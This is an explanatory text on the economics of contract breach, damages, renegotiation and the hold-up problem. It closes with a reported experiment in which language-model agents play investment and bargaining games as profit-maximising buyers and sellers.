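Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar describe a related problem they call manipulating credibility. Suppose the supplier's cost rises only to $115. It would lose $15 by delivering at $100 and $20 by breaching, so its threat to breach isn't credible. If it wasted $6 on overtime, its cost would rise to $121, and it would lose less by breaching than by delivering at $100. If it then got a price of $125, it would earn $4 instead of losing $15.

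A strict price cap would remove the incentive to inflate costs. If a batch costs the supplier $121 and a breach would cost it $20, the lowest price that would prevent a breach is $101. The supplier would lose $20 at that price, so it would do better to keep its costs down and deliver for $100. But a cap would not stop a supplier from reducing its breach cost, for example by taking on debts that lenders can collect before the customer collects damages. If this cut the breach cost to $5, the supplier could get $110 for a batch that cost $115 and lose $5 instead of $15.

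A seller can also manipulate its position by neglecting precautions, such as looking for a second source of metal or settling a labour dispute before it becomes a strike. Courts find this harder to detect than inflated costs, but the seller loses the savings that better preparation would have brought.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that serious manipulation weakens their case. They suggest that courts refuse to enforce a new price when they can see that the seller deliberately inflated its costs. The parties could also use a cost-plus contract, in which the buyer pays the seller's costs and an agreed profit, but the buyer then bears the risk of cost increases. Or they could limit their power to change the contract, but this can cause inefficient breaches, and the law makes it difficult. Schwartz and Sepe (2026), in *Deregulating Contracts*, object to these legal restrictions, arguing that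 parties should be as free to set the rules for changing a contract as they are to choose the quantity and quality of the goods.

### Threats to breach at a loss

People sometimes threaten to breach a contract even when breach would cost them more money than performance. *Threatening an "irrational" breach of contract* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2004) studies such threats with a focus on fairness. A seller that thinks the original terms have become unfair may dislike performing them for non-financial reasons.

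The credibility condition can include this resentment. If performing at the old price feels as bad to the seller as losing a further f dollars, its threat is credible when

C + f − p > D_S

Suppose the supplier's cost has risen to $115 and its breach cost is $20. If it cares only about money, it should deliver and lose $15. But if it resents taking a loss while the customer gains $60, and the resentment is as bad as losing another $10, delivering is as bad as losing $25, so it would rather breach. Its threat is credible for the same reason that responders in the ultimatum game can credibly threaten to refuse a small share.

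According to Parisi and Smith's summary in *El Derecho y la Economía de los comportamientos irracionales. Una introducción*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar conclude that courts should enforce changes to an agreement made under a credible threat, even if the threat seems irrational. Refusing to enforce them would not make the angry party more rational, and the threatened party would have to accept a breach instead of a new price. In the example, that breach would destroy a surplus of $45.

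This argument is convincing if the resentment comes from the change in costs. It is less convincing if the supplier becomes angry only because the customer refused its demand, since a rule against enforcement might have stopped the supplier from making that demand. Resentment is also easier to fake than a bill for metal. A court that accepted every claim of unfairness would enforce almost every change to a contract, and customers would again pay extra to suppliers that would have delivered anyway.

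Feelings can also make a party keep an agreement that it would profit from breaking. In a laboratory game reported in *Demand for Breach*, Wilkinson-Ryan offered people different amounts of money to break a deal with a partner. Some (18.6%) would do so for any profit, but 27.9% refused even the highest payment. For people who refuse like this, the full breach cost is much higher than the damages. A court that compared only costs and damages would sometimes find a threat credible when the person who made it would have kept the deal. *Economic Analysis of Contract Law from the Internal Point of View* builds on a similar distinction between people who obey legal rules whatever the consequences and people who respond only to sanctions.

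### Rescuing a deal or moving money

A threat of breach can rescue a deal if the supplier would have breached had it known from the start that no new price was possible. In that case, agreeing on a price that both sides prefer to a breach creates a gain. If the supplier would have delivered anyway, the higher price only moves money from the customer to the supplier.

| Cost of the batch | Supplier's breach cost | Without a new price, the supplier | Effect of a higher price |
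|---|---|---|---|
| $130 | $20 | Breaches | Saves a surplus of $30 |
| $130 | $60 | Delivers | Only moves money |
| $60 | Small for each day of delay | Delivers | Only moves money |
| $170 | $20 | Breaches | None, since no price suits both |

The same threat can both secure delivery and transfer money between the parties. In the first row, a $10 increase is enough to secure delivery. If the parties settle on $125, the other $15 is only a transfer.

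In a continuing relationship, whether the threat is credible also depends on how long the higher cost will last. Suppose the supplier charges $100, normally earns $40 a month from the customer, and would lose all future orders by breaching. At δ = 0.9, those orders are worth $360 today. If the cost rises to $130 for one month only, the supplier will deliver at a loss of $30 to keep them, so its threat is not credible even if a court would award the customer just $20. If the cost stays at $130 and the price at $100, the supplier has no future profits to protect, and the same threat becomes credible.

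## How high should the cost of breach be?

A high breach cost makes threats of breach less credible, but it can also deter breaches that would leave the two parties better off in total than performance would. These are called efficient breaches, and a well-chosen penalty permits them while preventing others.

Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay $100 for a machine that costs the seller $80 to build and is worth $130 to the buyer. Before the seller starts work, the buyer finds a rival supplier. Competition forces the rival to sell at cost, which is either $60 or $90. Buying from the rival would save $20 in production costs if its cost is $60 and waste $10 if its cost is $90.

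The buyer cares only about what it pays, so it switches if the rival's price plus the damages it owes the seller is less than $100. The last column of the table applies when the rival's two possible costs are equally likely.

| Damages | Rival charges $60 | Rival charges $90 | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Buyer switches | Buyer switches, wasting $10 | $55 |
| $20 | Buyer switches | Buyer stays | $60 |
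| $50 | Buyer stays, wasting $20 | Buyer stays | $50 |

Damages of $20 work best because they equal the seller's lost profit. If the price is p and the production cost is c, damages of p − c make the buyer switch only if the rival charges less than c. These are expectation damages for a breach by the buyer. Setting them doesn't require predicting the rival's price, but a court does need to know the seller's cost.

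### Why both parties may want moderate damages

A contract could instead list every event that might matter and what each party should do if it happens. A severe penalty would then do no harm, because the contract would never require wasteful performance. Real contracts leave most events out, since listing them takes time and courts cannot verify all of them. Shavell argued in *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract* (1980) that damages can substitute for the missing terms by leading the parties to do roughly what a complete contract would have required.

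Once a party wants to breach, the two sides disagree about damages, since one will pay them to the other. When they sign, however, they can adjust the price so that both gain from a better damages rule. *Economic Analysis of Contract Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives an example in which a buyer values a product at $100 and must spend $5 preparing for it. The seller's production cost has a 30% chance of being $20, a 50% chance of being $60, and a 20% chance of being $200. The first row of the table shows damages that cover only the buyer's preparation costs, and the second shows expectation damages.

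| Price | Damages | Seller delivers if the cost is | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5 | $20 | $13.50 | $5.50 |
| $75 | $25 | $20 or $60 | $20 | $19 |

The buyer pays $25 more under the second contract but still prefers it, because the chance of getting the product rises from 30% to 80%. If the seller had to deliver whatever the cost, the expected joint gain would fall from $39 to $19, the same as in the first row.

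Expectation damages are less attractive if the seller cannot easily bear the risk of paying them. Shavell describes a small toolmaker whose failure to deliver could stop a car factory's production line. The toolmaker might refuse a contract with expectation damages or charge a high price for it, so both sides could prefer lower damages or a list of accepted excuses.

Courts may also misjudge the loss from a breach, which is one reason to set the damages in the contract. These are called stipulated or liquidated damages. Courts generally enforce them but sometimes reject a sum they consider excessive. Shavell thinks rejecting it is a mistake if the parties really wanted the high sum, but that doing so can protect someone who signed without reading carefully.

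The right cost of breach can change over time. In *Dynamic Contract Breach*, Zhang (2008) uses this idea to explain why hotels charge more for late cancellations. Suppose a guest who cancels at the last minute costs the hotel $80 in profit. After an early cancellation, the hotel has a 50% chance of finding another guest in the low season and a 90% chance in the high season, so it expects to lose $40 or $8. The late fee should therefore exceed the early one by $40 in the low season and $72 in the high season.

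### When the parties can renegotiate

The waste in the machine example occurs only if the buyer and seller can't renegotiate their contract. Suppose damages are $50 and the rival charges $60. The buyer would save $40 before damages by switching, and the seller would lose $20 in profit by releasing it. Both gain if the buyer pays the seller between $20 and $40 for its release. If there are no damages and the rival charges $90, the seller can keep the sale by cutting its price to between $80 and $90.

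If the parties always reach such deals, the buyer gets the machine from the cheaper producer whatever damages the contract sets. The penalty only affects how they divide the money. The buyer can leave for $20 if damages are $20, but a penalty of $50 lets the seller ask for up to $40. A buyer who foresees this will want a lower contract price in return for accepting the higher penalty. Shavell (1984), in *The Design of Contracts and Remedies for Breach*, likewise finds that both damages and renegotiation lead parties to act approximately as they would under a detailed contract.

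Renegotiation can fail if one side has private information. Suppose the penalty is $50 and only the buyer knows whether the rival charges $60 or $75, which are equally likely. The buyer would pay up to $40 to be released from the contract in the first case and up to $25 in the second. Asking for $25 would earn the seller $25 for certain. Asking for $40 would earn it $30 on average, because the buyer would accept half the time and the seller would otherwise keep its usual $20 profit. The seller therefore asks for $40, and the buyer stays whenever the rival charges $75, even though the rival could build the machine for $5 less than the seller can.

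Bargaining also takes time and money. Arranging a release that costs $25 in legal fees is not worth it to save $20 in production costs. With damages of $20, the buyer can pay and leave without negotiating, so expectation damages are still useful when renegotiation is possible but expensive.

### Penalties that take a rival's profit

So far, the rival has made no profit, so the buyer and seller could gain nothing at its expense. Now suppose the rival can choose its price and its cost is $60. With damages of $20, it can charge just under $80 and still win the sale, making a profit of about $20. With damages of $40, it can charge no more than $60, so it makes no profit. The buyer pays $100 in total either way, but the higher damages shift the rival's $20 profit to the seller, who can share it with the buyer through a lower contract price.

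Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in 1987 that this can keep out efficient rivals. If the seller doesn't know whether the rival's cost is $60 or $75, damages of $25 let the rival compete in either case. Damages of $40 shut out a rival with a cost of $75 but take more from one with a cost of $60. The seller's average profit is again $30 with the higher damages and $25 with the lower, so it chooses the higher damages, which sometimes exclude a more efficient rival.

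Renegotiation undermines this strategy. A rival that knows the seller earns only $20 if the buyer stays can offer the machine for $79. Switching would save the buyer $21, which isn't enough to cover $40 in damages, so the seller does better by reducing the damages to between $20 and $21. The rival then keeps most of its profit.

Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, find that renegotiation removes the barrier to entry unless the seller can also invest in the relationship. If the seller has reduced its own cost to $70, for example, it will not accept less than $30 to release the buyer, so the rival must charge less than $70. A high penalty lets the seller profit from its lower cost even when the buyer leaves, which encourages it to spend too much on reducing costs. Spier and Whinston conclude that the parties will set the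 penalty too high if the rival has market power and a court cannot verify the seller's cost. If the rival prices competitively, the parties choose an efficient penalty.

Landeo and Spier (2015), in *Stipulated Damages as a Rent-Extraction Mechanism*, tested the simpler model, without investment, on 105 Yale students. Each group of three had a seller with a cost of 1,300 tokens, a buyer who valued the product at 1,600, and a rival with a cost of either 100 or 600. The seller could set damages of 100, 500 or 1,000. In theory, the seller should choose 1,000 if renegotiation is impossible and the rival has the low cost. With renegotiation, damages should end up at 100.

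Most sellers asked for lower damages than the theory predicted. In the later low-cost rounds without renegotiation, two thirds chose 500. Landeo and Spier conclude that sellers expected others to reject unfair terms. Concern for the other players does not explain the lower demands, because sellers who could impose a division on the group always chose 1,000 when the rival had the low cost. Damages of 500 also made an even split possible, since a low-cost rival that charged 600 would leave each player with 500 tokens.

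The chance to renegotiate made final damages of 100 about 20 percentage points more likely, but it protected rivals less than expected. Sellers and buyers renegotiated in only 35% of cases. The share of sellers who captured some of the rival's profit fell by about 14 points, but the drop was only marginally significant, and it was not significant in the last three rounds. Renegotiation did not significantly reduce exclusion either. When a high-cost rival's cost was hidden, the rival lost the sale in six of eight groups with renegotiation and three of nine without, but there were too few groups to show that renegotiation made exclusion worse.

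### Contracts that either side can pay to leave

Computer scientists have used penalties to give software agents more freedom to trade. For example, an agent that allocates deliveries may have to accept a job before it knows whether it can find a truck. A binding contract makes this risky, and a contract that covers every possible event would be too long. In *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, Sandholm and Lesser (2001) propose contracts that either party can leave at any time by paying the other a preset penalty. The two penalties set the level of commitment, and neither party has to prove its reason for leaving.

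Their main example has a buyer who needs a task done and a seller who can do only one task. Both may receive a better offer after they sign. The buyer's best alternative is equally likely to cost anything from $0 to $100, and the seller's is equally likely to pay anything from $0 to $110. These average $50 and $55, so the buyer would not commit to paying more than $50, the seller would not commit to accepting less than $55, and no binding price can suit both.

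Now suppose the price is $52.50 and the penalty for leaving is $30 for the buyer and $20 for the seller. Each learns only its own outside offer, and the seller decides first whether to leave. If the seller stays, the buyer leaves only for an outside offer below $22.50, which it has with probability 22.5%.

A seller with an outside offer of b gets b − 20 by leaving. If it stays, the buyer may leave instead, in which case the seller can take its outside offer and collect $30 as well. The seller therefore leaves only if

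b − 20 > 0.225 × (b + 30) + 0.775 × 52.50

which means an offer above $87. If it ignored the chance that the buyer would leave, it would go for anything above $72.50.

This waiting can keep a bad contract in force. Suppose the seller has an outside offer of $80 and the buyer has one of $30. Both stay, and the buyer pays the seller $52.50. If the seller had left, it would have had $60 after paying the penalty, and the buyer would have paid only $10 in total. Both would have been better off, but the seller didn't know that the buyer would stay.

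Even so, both parties are better off on average with the contract than without one. It keeps them together when both have poor outside offers and lets either one leave for a very good offer.

| Arrangement | Buyer's average cost | Seller's average income | Joint gain over no contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | $50.00 | $55.00 | $0 |
| Penalties of $30 and $20 | $45.80 | $61.70 | $10.90 |
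| Penalties of $19.20 and $3.10 | $46.90 | $65.40 | $13.50 |

The third row shows the best penalties at a price of $52.50. The seller's penalty can be very low because the seller is already reluctant to leave, hoping to collect from the buyer. A perfect arrangement, which would keep the contract only when keeping it was efficient, would yield a joint gain of about $15.20.

Sandholm and Lesser prove that for any binding contract, some breach penalties would make both parties better off, provided that outside offers have a limited range and there is some chance of a sufficiently good one. Very high penalties have the same effect as a binding contract, so the parties lose nothing by having the option to set lower ones. The result assumes that both parties care only about average payoffs and know how likely each outside offer is. If both have uncertain alternatives, one party's mistaken beliefs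 can also hurt the other, because they affect when the mistaken party breaches.

The parties could instead announce their decisions at the same time. If both want to leave, the contract could require both to pay their penalties or excuse both. For any given penalties, these rules lead to different decisions, and the seller is most reluctant to leave when it has to decide first. But *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm and Zhou, 1999) shows that the rules produce the same expected total gain once the price and penalties are optimised for each. This result does not hold if the parties are not risk neutral.

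Sandholm and Zhou also find that the parties can divide the gain in any way that benefits both without reducing the total gain. They can do this by bargaining over the price first and then choosing the best penalties for that price. If they fix the penalties first, some divisions will reduce the total gain. *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm et al., 1999) provides methods for calculating the price and penalties, and extends them to contracts with more than two parties.

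In a network of contracts, one agent's exit can prompt others to leave theirs, and agents may repeatedly leave and rejoin the same deals. Sandholm and Lesser recommend penalties that rise over time, so that agents can change plans cheaply at first but eventually find it too expensive to keep canceling. Mitsubishi has used leveled commitment contracts in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

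### Parties who value keeping their word

These calculations assume that people break a contract whenever it pays, but some people in Wilkinson-Ryan's experiment refused to. If breaking a promise feels as bad to the buyer of the machine as losing m dollars, it switches only if the rival's price plus damages plus m is below $100. With damages of $20 and m = 25, it stays even when the rival charges $60. The law could offset this by lowering damages if every buyer felt the same way. But if some buyers care only about money, zero damages would let them make the wasteful switch at $90.

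The effect also depends on what people think they have promised. *Economic Analysis of Contract Law from the Internal Point of View* distinguishes between a duty to perform or pay for the other side's loss and a duty to perform unless the other side releases you. Suppose the machine contract sets damages of only $5, although the seller would lose $20:

| How the buyer sees its duty | Rival charges $60 | Rival charges $90 |
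|---|---|---|
| No duty beyond what a court enforces | Switches | Switches |
| Perform or pay the stated $5 | Switches | Switches |
| Perform or pay the seller's full loss | Switches | Stays |
| Perform unless released | Stays unless released | Stays |

Only the third buyer always makes the efficient choice without negotiating. The fourth can also make the efficient choice by paying the seller for a release, but it bargains from a weaker position than a buyer willing to breach. The seller can ask for up to $40, even though the contract would let the buyer leave for $5.

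Writing a penalty into the contract may change how people see their duty. A buyer who felt bound to perform might read the clause as permission to leave if they pay. That reading would help when the rival charges $60, but could cause waste at $90 if the penalty is too low. But a buyer who treats the penalty as a rough estimate of the seller's loss may still feel obliged to cover the full loss.

Shavell argues that breach is immoral only when it breaks the promise the parties would have made if they had considered every possibility, so failing to do what the contract literally requires is not always immoral. A machine buyer who pays $20 and leaves for the $60 rival has kept that promise, while one who pays too little and switches to the $90 rival has broken it.

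Higher damages can also discourage efficient breach by people who already feel bound to cover the other side's loss. If damages were $50 for every breach, these people might think they owed $50 and refuse to switch to the $60 rival. *Economic Analysis of Contract Law from the Internal Point of View* therefore supports extra damages only for wilful breach, which it defines as giving too little weight to the other party's loss. The extra damages then deter people who would otherwise ignore that loss, without discouraging conscientious people from efficient breach.

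## Does a contract that can be renegotiated still protect an investment?

If costs change after two parties sign a contract, renegotiation can save them from a wasteful breach. But the prospect of new terms can also stop a party from investing in the relationship. *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (Edlin and Reichelstein, 1996) cites the classic example of Fisher Body, a supplier that used specialised dies to stamp car bodies for General Motors. Such dies are worth much less to a supplier without that customer. Once the supplier has paid for them, the customer can insist on a lower price, and the supplier will do better to accept it than to lose the sale. A supplier that foresees this problem, known as hold-up, may not buy the dies, even if both sides would gain from the investment.

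### Four contracts, solved backwards

Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) studied the problem with a simple game in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* A seller can spend €8 to adapt a unit to one buyer's needs. The unit is worth €22 to the buyer if adapted and €10 if not, and nothing to anyone else. Adapting it therefore raises the surplus from €10 to €14. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the unit, but a court cannot verify it, so no contract can make the price depend on it.

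Without a contract, the buyer names a price after the seller has decided whether to adapt, and the seller accepts or rejects it. A seller that has adapted has already spent the €8, so it would accept even €1, which reduces its loss from €8 to €7. The buyer can therefore offer almost nothing for either version of the unit, and the seller does better not to adapt.

The parties could instead consider a contract for a sale at €15. The seller would receive €15 whatever it did, so it would not spend the €8. The buyer would then pay €15 for something worth €10, so it would refuse to sign, and the parties would lose even the €10 surplus.

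An option contract lets the buyer choose, after seeing the unit, whether to buy it for €15. If the buyer declines, no sale can ever take place. The buyer will pay €15 for a unit worth €22 but not for one worth €10, so the seller has to adapt the unit to make the sale. Each side then ends up with €7.

Now suppose the buyer can let the option lapse and then offer its own price. It will do so even if the seller has adapted the unit, because the seller will accept €1, just as it would without a contract. The seller foresees this and does not adapt.

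| Arrangement | Seller's payoff if it adapts | Seller's payoff if it does not | Predicted outcome | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | About −€8 | About €0 | No investment | €10 |
| Fixed price of €15 | €7 | €15 | Buyer refuses to sign | €0 |
| Option at €15, no later sale | €7 | €0 | Investment | €14 |
| Option at €15, renegotiable | About −€8 | About €0 | No investment | €10 |

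Only the firm option produces investment, and it does so by ruling out a deal that both parties would later want. If the buyer let the option on an adapted unit lapse, a unit worth €22 would go unsold, and both would gain by agreeing on a new price. The option works only if they commit in advance not to do this, which is difficult when the law lets parties change their contracts by mutual consent.

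The timing of the renegotiation also matters. Suppose the buyer needs the unit by a certain day and can use its option until the end of that day. The buyer may still ask for a lower price, but if the seller refuses, the buyer does best to pay €15 and gain €7. Its threat to walk away is therefore not credible, and the seller can safely adapt the unit. The threat becomes credible only if a sale is still possible after the option has lapsed. *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored* examines how to model buyers who propose inefficient actions to improve their bargaining position. Under the approach it favours, a buyer's option is enough to produce efficient outcomes in several models where it had appeared insufficient.

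### Whose payoff the investment raises

The prediction for the renegotiable option changes if the investment benefits the seller directly. Suppose the unit is always worth €22 to the buyer and costs the seller €12 to make, but the seller can spend €8 on a tool that reduces the production cost to zero. The surplus is again €10 without the investment and €14 with it.

Without a contract, the buyer offers just enough to cover the seller's production cost, which is €12 without the tool and almost nothing with it, so the seller doesn't invest. If a contract gives the seller the right to deliver the unit and collect €15, the seller earns €7 with the tool and €3 without it. The buyer can ask for a lower price, but the seller can refuse, deliver the unit and, if necessary, prove in court that it did.

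Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) give a general version of this solution in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*. The seller decides whether to deliver, and the contract sets one payment for delivery and another for non-delivery. Nöldeke and Schmidt prove that such contracts can lead to efficient investment and trade in a standard model of hold-up, provided courts can verify delivery. The parties do not need to design special rules for renegotiation.

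Edlin and Reichelstein show that even an ordinary fixed-price contract can protect a seller's investment in lower costs, as long as it specifies the right quantity. Suppose a supplier makes batches of parts for $60 each and can buy a machine that would reduce this to $50. The customer is equally likely to need 4 or 10 batches over the year. Each batch it needs is worth $160 to it, and any extra batches are worth nothing. The machine would save $10 per batch on an average of 7 batches, so it is worth buying if it costs less than $70.

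With no contract, and with an even split of the gains from trade, the supplier keeps only half of the saving. It would refuse to pay more than $35 for the machine. Now suppose the two sign a contract for 7 batches, which a court will enforce to the letter, and later renegotiate the quantity:

| Batches needed | Actual saving from the machine | Supplier's gain from the machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
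| 10 | $100 | $85 | −$15 |
| 4 | $40 | $55 | +$15 |
| Average | $70 | $70 | $0 |

When the customer needs 10 batches, the supplier keeps the full saving on the 7 in the contract but only half of it on the 3 extra ones. Edlin and Reichelstein call the shortfall a holdup tax. When the customer needs only 4, it has to pay the supplier to cancel the other 3, and it pays more if the supplier has the machine, because the supplier would have made a larger profit on those batches. This reward for savings on batches that nobody makes is a breach subsidy. At 7 batches, the tax and the subsidy offset each other, and the supplier will buy the machine whenever it costs less than $70.

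The same quantity works for any proportional split of the gains from renegotiation, as long as the split stays fixed. If the court awards expectation damages instead, the customer can cancel unneeded batches by paying the supplier's lost profit. The supplier then keeps the full saving on every cancelled batch, so the subsidy is larger and the right quantity falls to 6.

This result reconciles two earlier predictions. Economists who studied hold-up expected parties to invest too little, while Shavell and others had shown that expectation damages can make them invest too much. According to Edlin and Reichelstein, either can happen if the contract sets the wrong quantity. When both parties have to invest, expectation damages generally fail, but strict enforcement of the contract can still work under an additional condition on the parties' costs and valuations.

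In the Hoppe–Schmitz game, however, the seller pays for an improvement that benefits the buyer. Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, call such investments cooperative and those that benefit the investor selfish. They find that if the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, a contract for a cooperative investment is no better than signing nothing and negotiating after the investment.

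A fixed price rewards a seller for reducing its own costs, because the seller keeps the saving, but not for improving the product, because the price is the same for a better unit. This problem can also arise when the buyer cannot dictate the new price. If the two split the value of the unit evenly after the option lapses, the seller gets €11 for an adapted unit and €5 for an ordinary one, and the extra €6 does not cover the €8 cost of adapting it. The seller would need more than two thirds of the value to make adapting worthwhile, and if it could get that much, it would adapt the unit without a contract.

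Many investments lie between the two cases. *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems* considers an asset that is worth most to one party but also has some value to the party that invests in it. Investing can then improve the investor's bargaining position, because the investor has a better fallback if talks fail. If this effect is stronger than the hold-up effect, an option contract leads to efficient investment even when the parties can renegotiate. Otherwise, efficiency is difficult and often impossible to achieve.

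Purely cooperative investments matter in practice. In *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Threat-Point Effect*, Itoh and Morita (2011) give the example of Japanese car suppliers that design parts to meet one manufacturer's requirements. A study they cite found that 30.6% of these suppliers' spending on capital equipment was useful only for a particular manufacturer.

### What people did

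Hoppe and Schmitz ran their experiment with 960 participants, and each pair played once for real money. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) list the results for the four arrangements. The percentages count a pair as without investment if either party declined to take part.

| Arrangement | Theory predicts | Pairs in which the seller invested |
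|---|---|---|
| No contract | No investment | 41.5% (22 of 53) |
| Fixed price | No investment | 23.4% (15 of 64) |
| Option, no later sale | Investment | 90.9% (50 of 55) |
| Option, renegotiable | No investment | 67.2% (43 of 64) |

The firm option worked best, as predicted, and the fixed price did worse than no contract. But many sellers invested even when nothing protected them, and the renegotiable option raised investment by about 26 percentage points, although in theory it should have made no difference.

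Fairness could explain why sellers invest without a contract. A buyer who wants both sides to gain equally would pay €15 for an adapted unit, which leaves each side €7 after the seller's €8 cost. For an ordinary unit, the equal price is €5. A seller who expects these prices can therefore spend €8 to earn €10 more in revenue. This requires the buyer to count the seller's sunk cost, because an even split of the unit's value would not make the investment worthwhile.

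The effect of the renegotiable option is harder to explain this way, because standard models of fairness assume that people care about final payoffs, and the buyer can choose the same prices with or without the option. Hoppe and Schmitz therefore suggest that the contract acted as a reference point, an idea Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed in 2008. On this view, the terms people sign shape what they later feel entitled to. A seller who has signed an option at €15 and adapted the unit may see an offer of €5 as an attempt to take €10 away, while the same offer without a contract might just seem low. Rejecting an offer of €5 costs the seller €5 and the buyer €17, so resentment can easily make the seller's threat to reject it credible. A buyer who also thinks €15 is the proper price may pay it willingly.

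The experiment does not measure these feelings, so this explanation is only a possibility. Bartling and Schmidt (2012) provide more direct evidence in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*. In their buyer–seller experiment, an initial contract had a highly significant effect on how people renegotiated.

### What language-model agents did

A reference point can protect an investment only if the parties respond to it. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues tested whether language-model agents respond to one, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. They gave each agent the full rules and told it to maximise its company's profit. The agents played the four arrangements of Hoppe and Schmitz and a fifth without a contract, in which the prompt gave $15,000 as a commonly quoted, non-binding price.

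Yao and colleagues used the same numbers as in the human experiment, but in thousands of dollars, and tripled all of them in half of the 96 scenarios. In one scenario, a seller could adapt a water-treatment unit to an aquarium's tanks. Three pairings played each scenario under all five arrangements, for a total of 1,440 games. Opus sold to Sol in one pairing, Sol sold to Opus in another, and Sol played both roles in the third.

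Sellers invested in all 288 games with the firm option and in none of the 864 games with the renegotiable option, no contract or the quoted price. When the contract fixed the price, every buyer refused to sign. One seller explained its decision under the renegotiable option: "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

No seller invested under the renegotiable option, so these games could not show how a buyer would have treated a seller that did. Yao and colleagues therefore asked buyer agents separately what they would do if the seller had adapted the unit. No buyer used the option to buy at the agreed price. The buyers offered at most $1,000, whether the unit was worth $22,000 or, with the numbers tripled, $66,000. A seller that had counted on a fair price would have lost nearly the whole cost of adapting.

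To test whether the instruction to maximise profit had caused this behaviour, Yao and colleagues ran another 1,152 games, half of them without it. They also stopped asking sellers to state their expected revenue before deciding, since that question could have prompted the calculation. Sellers still invested in every game with the firm option and in none with the renegotiable option or no contract. But the prompts still described the agents as sales or procurement agents for a company, and half of the prompts called the payoffs "profit", so the results provide little evidence about agents with a broader role, such as looking after a long-term partnership.

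### Calculation or a remembered answer?

Hold-up is a textbook problem, so a model could have learned that an option protects investment only when it can't be renegotiated. It could also have used a simple rule, such as investing whenever the option price exceeds the cost of adapting. With the original numbers, such a rule gives the same answer as solving the game.

Yao and colleagues tested this by changing the numbers in 32 scenarios. In one, adapting the unit cost the seller $8,000 and raised the unit's value from $14,000 to $42,000, and the option price was $10,000. The buyer would use the option even if the seller did nothing, so adapting would reduce the seller's profit from $10,000 to $2,000. Sellers faced this kind of decision in 48 games and never adapted the unit, although the option price exceeded the cost of adapting in every game.

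In other scenarios, adapting was necessary to make the sale but cost more than the option price. For example, a seller might have to spend $30,000 to sell a unit for $21,000. There is less evidence from these scenarios because neither party could gain from such a contract, and one or both usually declined to sign it. Only nine games reached the investment decision, all with Opus as the seller, and Opus never invested. When the new option price made investment profitable, sellers invested every time.

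An option can therefore protect an investment in this game only if its price is higher than both the cost of adapting and the value of the unadapted unit, and lower than the value of the adapted unit. A price below this range either fails to cover the cost or lets the seller make the sale without investing, and a price above it gives the buyer no reason to buy.

A last study reversed the roles. The buyer made the investment, and the seller was a program that maximised its own revenue. In one scenario, a film studio could choose among four levels of investment in equipment that only worked with one seller's product:

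| Investment | Cost | Value of the product to the studio | Studio's profit if it sets the price | Studio's profit if the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $80,000 | $79,500 | $500 |
| Level 1 | $15,000 | $145,000 | $129,500 | −$14,500 |
| Level 2 | $30,000 | $167,500 | $137,000 | −$29,500 |
| Level 3 | $45,000 | $172,500 | $127,000 | −$44,500 |

The program would accept any price of at least $500, so the studio should choose level 2. But if the program set the price itself, it would leave the studio only $500 of the product's value, so the studio should invest nothing. Opus and Sol made the most profitable choice in all 768 of their decisions across 96 such scenarios.

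Two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, also nearly always refused to invest when the program set the price. But they did much worse when they could set it. The best possible profit averaged $137,000. Luna fell short of it by an average of $88,900 and Haiku by $31,800. Luna's main mistake was to offer far more than the program required. When the prompt included the prices the program would accept, Luna's average shortfall dropped to $37,200 and Haiku's to $5,100. A weaker agent may therefore fail to benefit from bargaining power that would, in theory, solve the hold-up problem.

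### Beyond a single, fully specified deal

These results are strong evidence about how two models play a fully specified game. Each agent knew every cost and value, the order of the moves, and that it would never meet the other again. The agents saw only each other's moves, so they could not make promises, argue about fairness or explain a low offer. Yao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which promises and threats between people reduced hold-up. The comparison with Hoppe and Schmitz's participants is indirect, since people and agents played under different conditions and incentives.

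Suppliers often sell to the same customer repeatedly. If the Hoppe–Schmitz game took place every month, the buyer could make a legally unenforceable promise to pay €8 for an adapted unit, just enough to cover the seller's cost. The buyer would gain €14 a month, compared with €10 if the seller never invested. Breaking the promise once would save the buyer €8 but cost it €4 in every later month if the seller stopped investing. The promise is then worth keeping if the monthly discount factor is at least two thirds.

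Itoh and Morita show that a formal contract can make such a promise easier to keep when the investment reduces what the seller could earn elsewhere. Suppose a seller can print a company's logo on a batch of pens for $10. The printed batch is worth $70 to the company, but the seller could get only $25 for it elsewhere because the logo would have to be removed. A plain batch is worth $30 to the company and sells for $40 elsewhere. The company must promise at least $50 to persuade the seller to print the logo, which covers the $10 cost and the $40 the seller could get for plain pens.

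If the promise is informal, the company can save $25 by offering only $25 once the seller has printed the logo. A contract that fixes the price at $40 reduces the gain from cheating to $10, the part of the payment that still depends on trust. The contract alone would not be enough to get the logo printed, since the seller would earn $40 for plain pens and only $30 for printed ones. But because the company earns $20 a month from the relationship, it will keep its word at any discount factor above one third, compared with about 0.56 without the contract.

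The contract can help only because printing the logo makes the pens less valuable to other buyers. Otherwise, the company would have the same incentive to cheat with or without a fixed price. In Itoh and Morita's model, a formal contract can therefore support a cooperative investment only if the company has enough future business to lose and investing leaves the seller worse off when trade breaks down.

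## Can a punishment for breach survive renegotiation?

Many agreements cannot be enforced in court, so the main penalty for breaking one is the loss of future dealings. The parties can agree to cancel that penalty, which weakens it as a threat.

Suppose the supplier and customer trade every month without an enforceable contract. The supplier can deliver good parts or cheap ones, and the customer can pay in full or hold money back. At the end of the month, each learns what the other did. The table gives their monthly payoffs in thousands of dollars, with the supplier's first.

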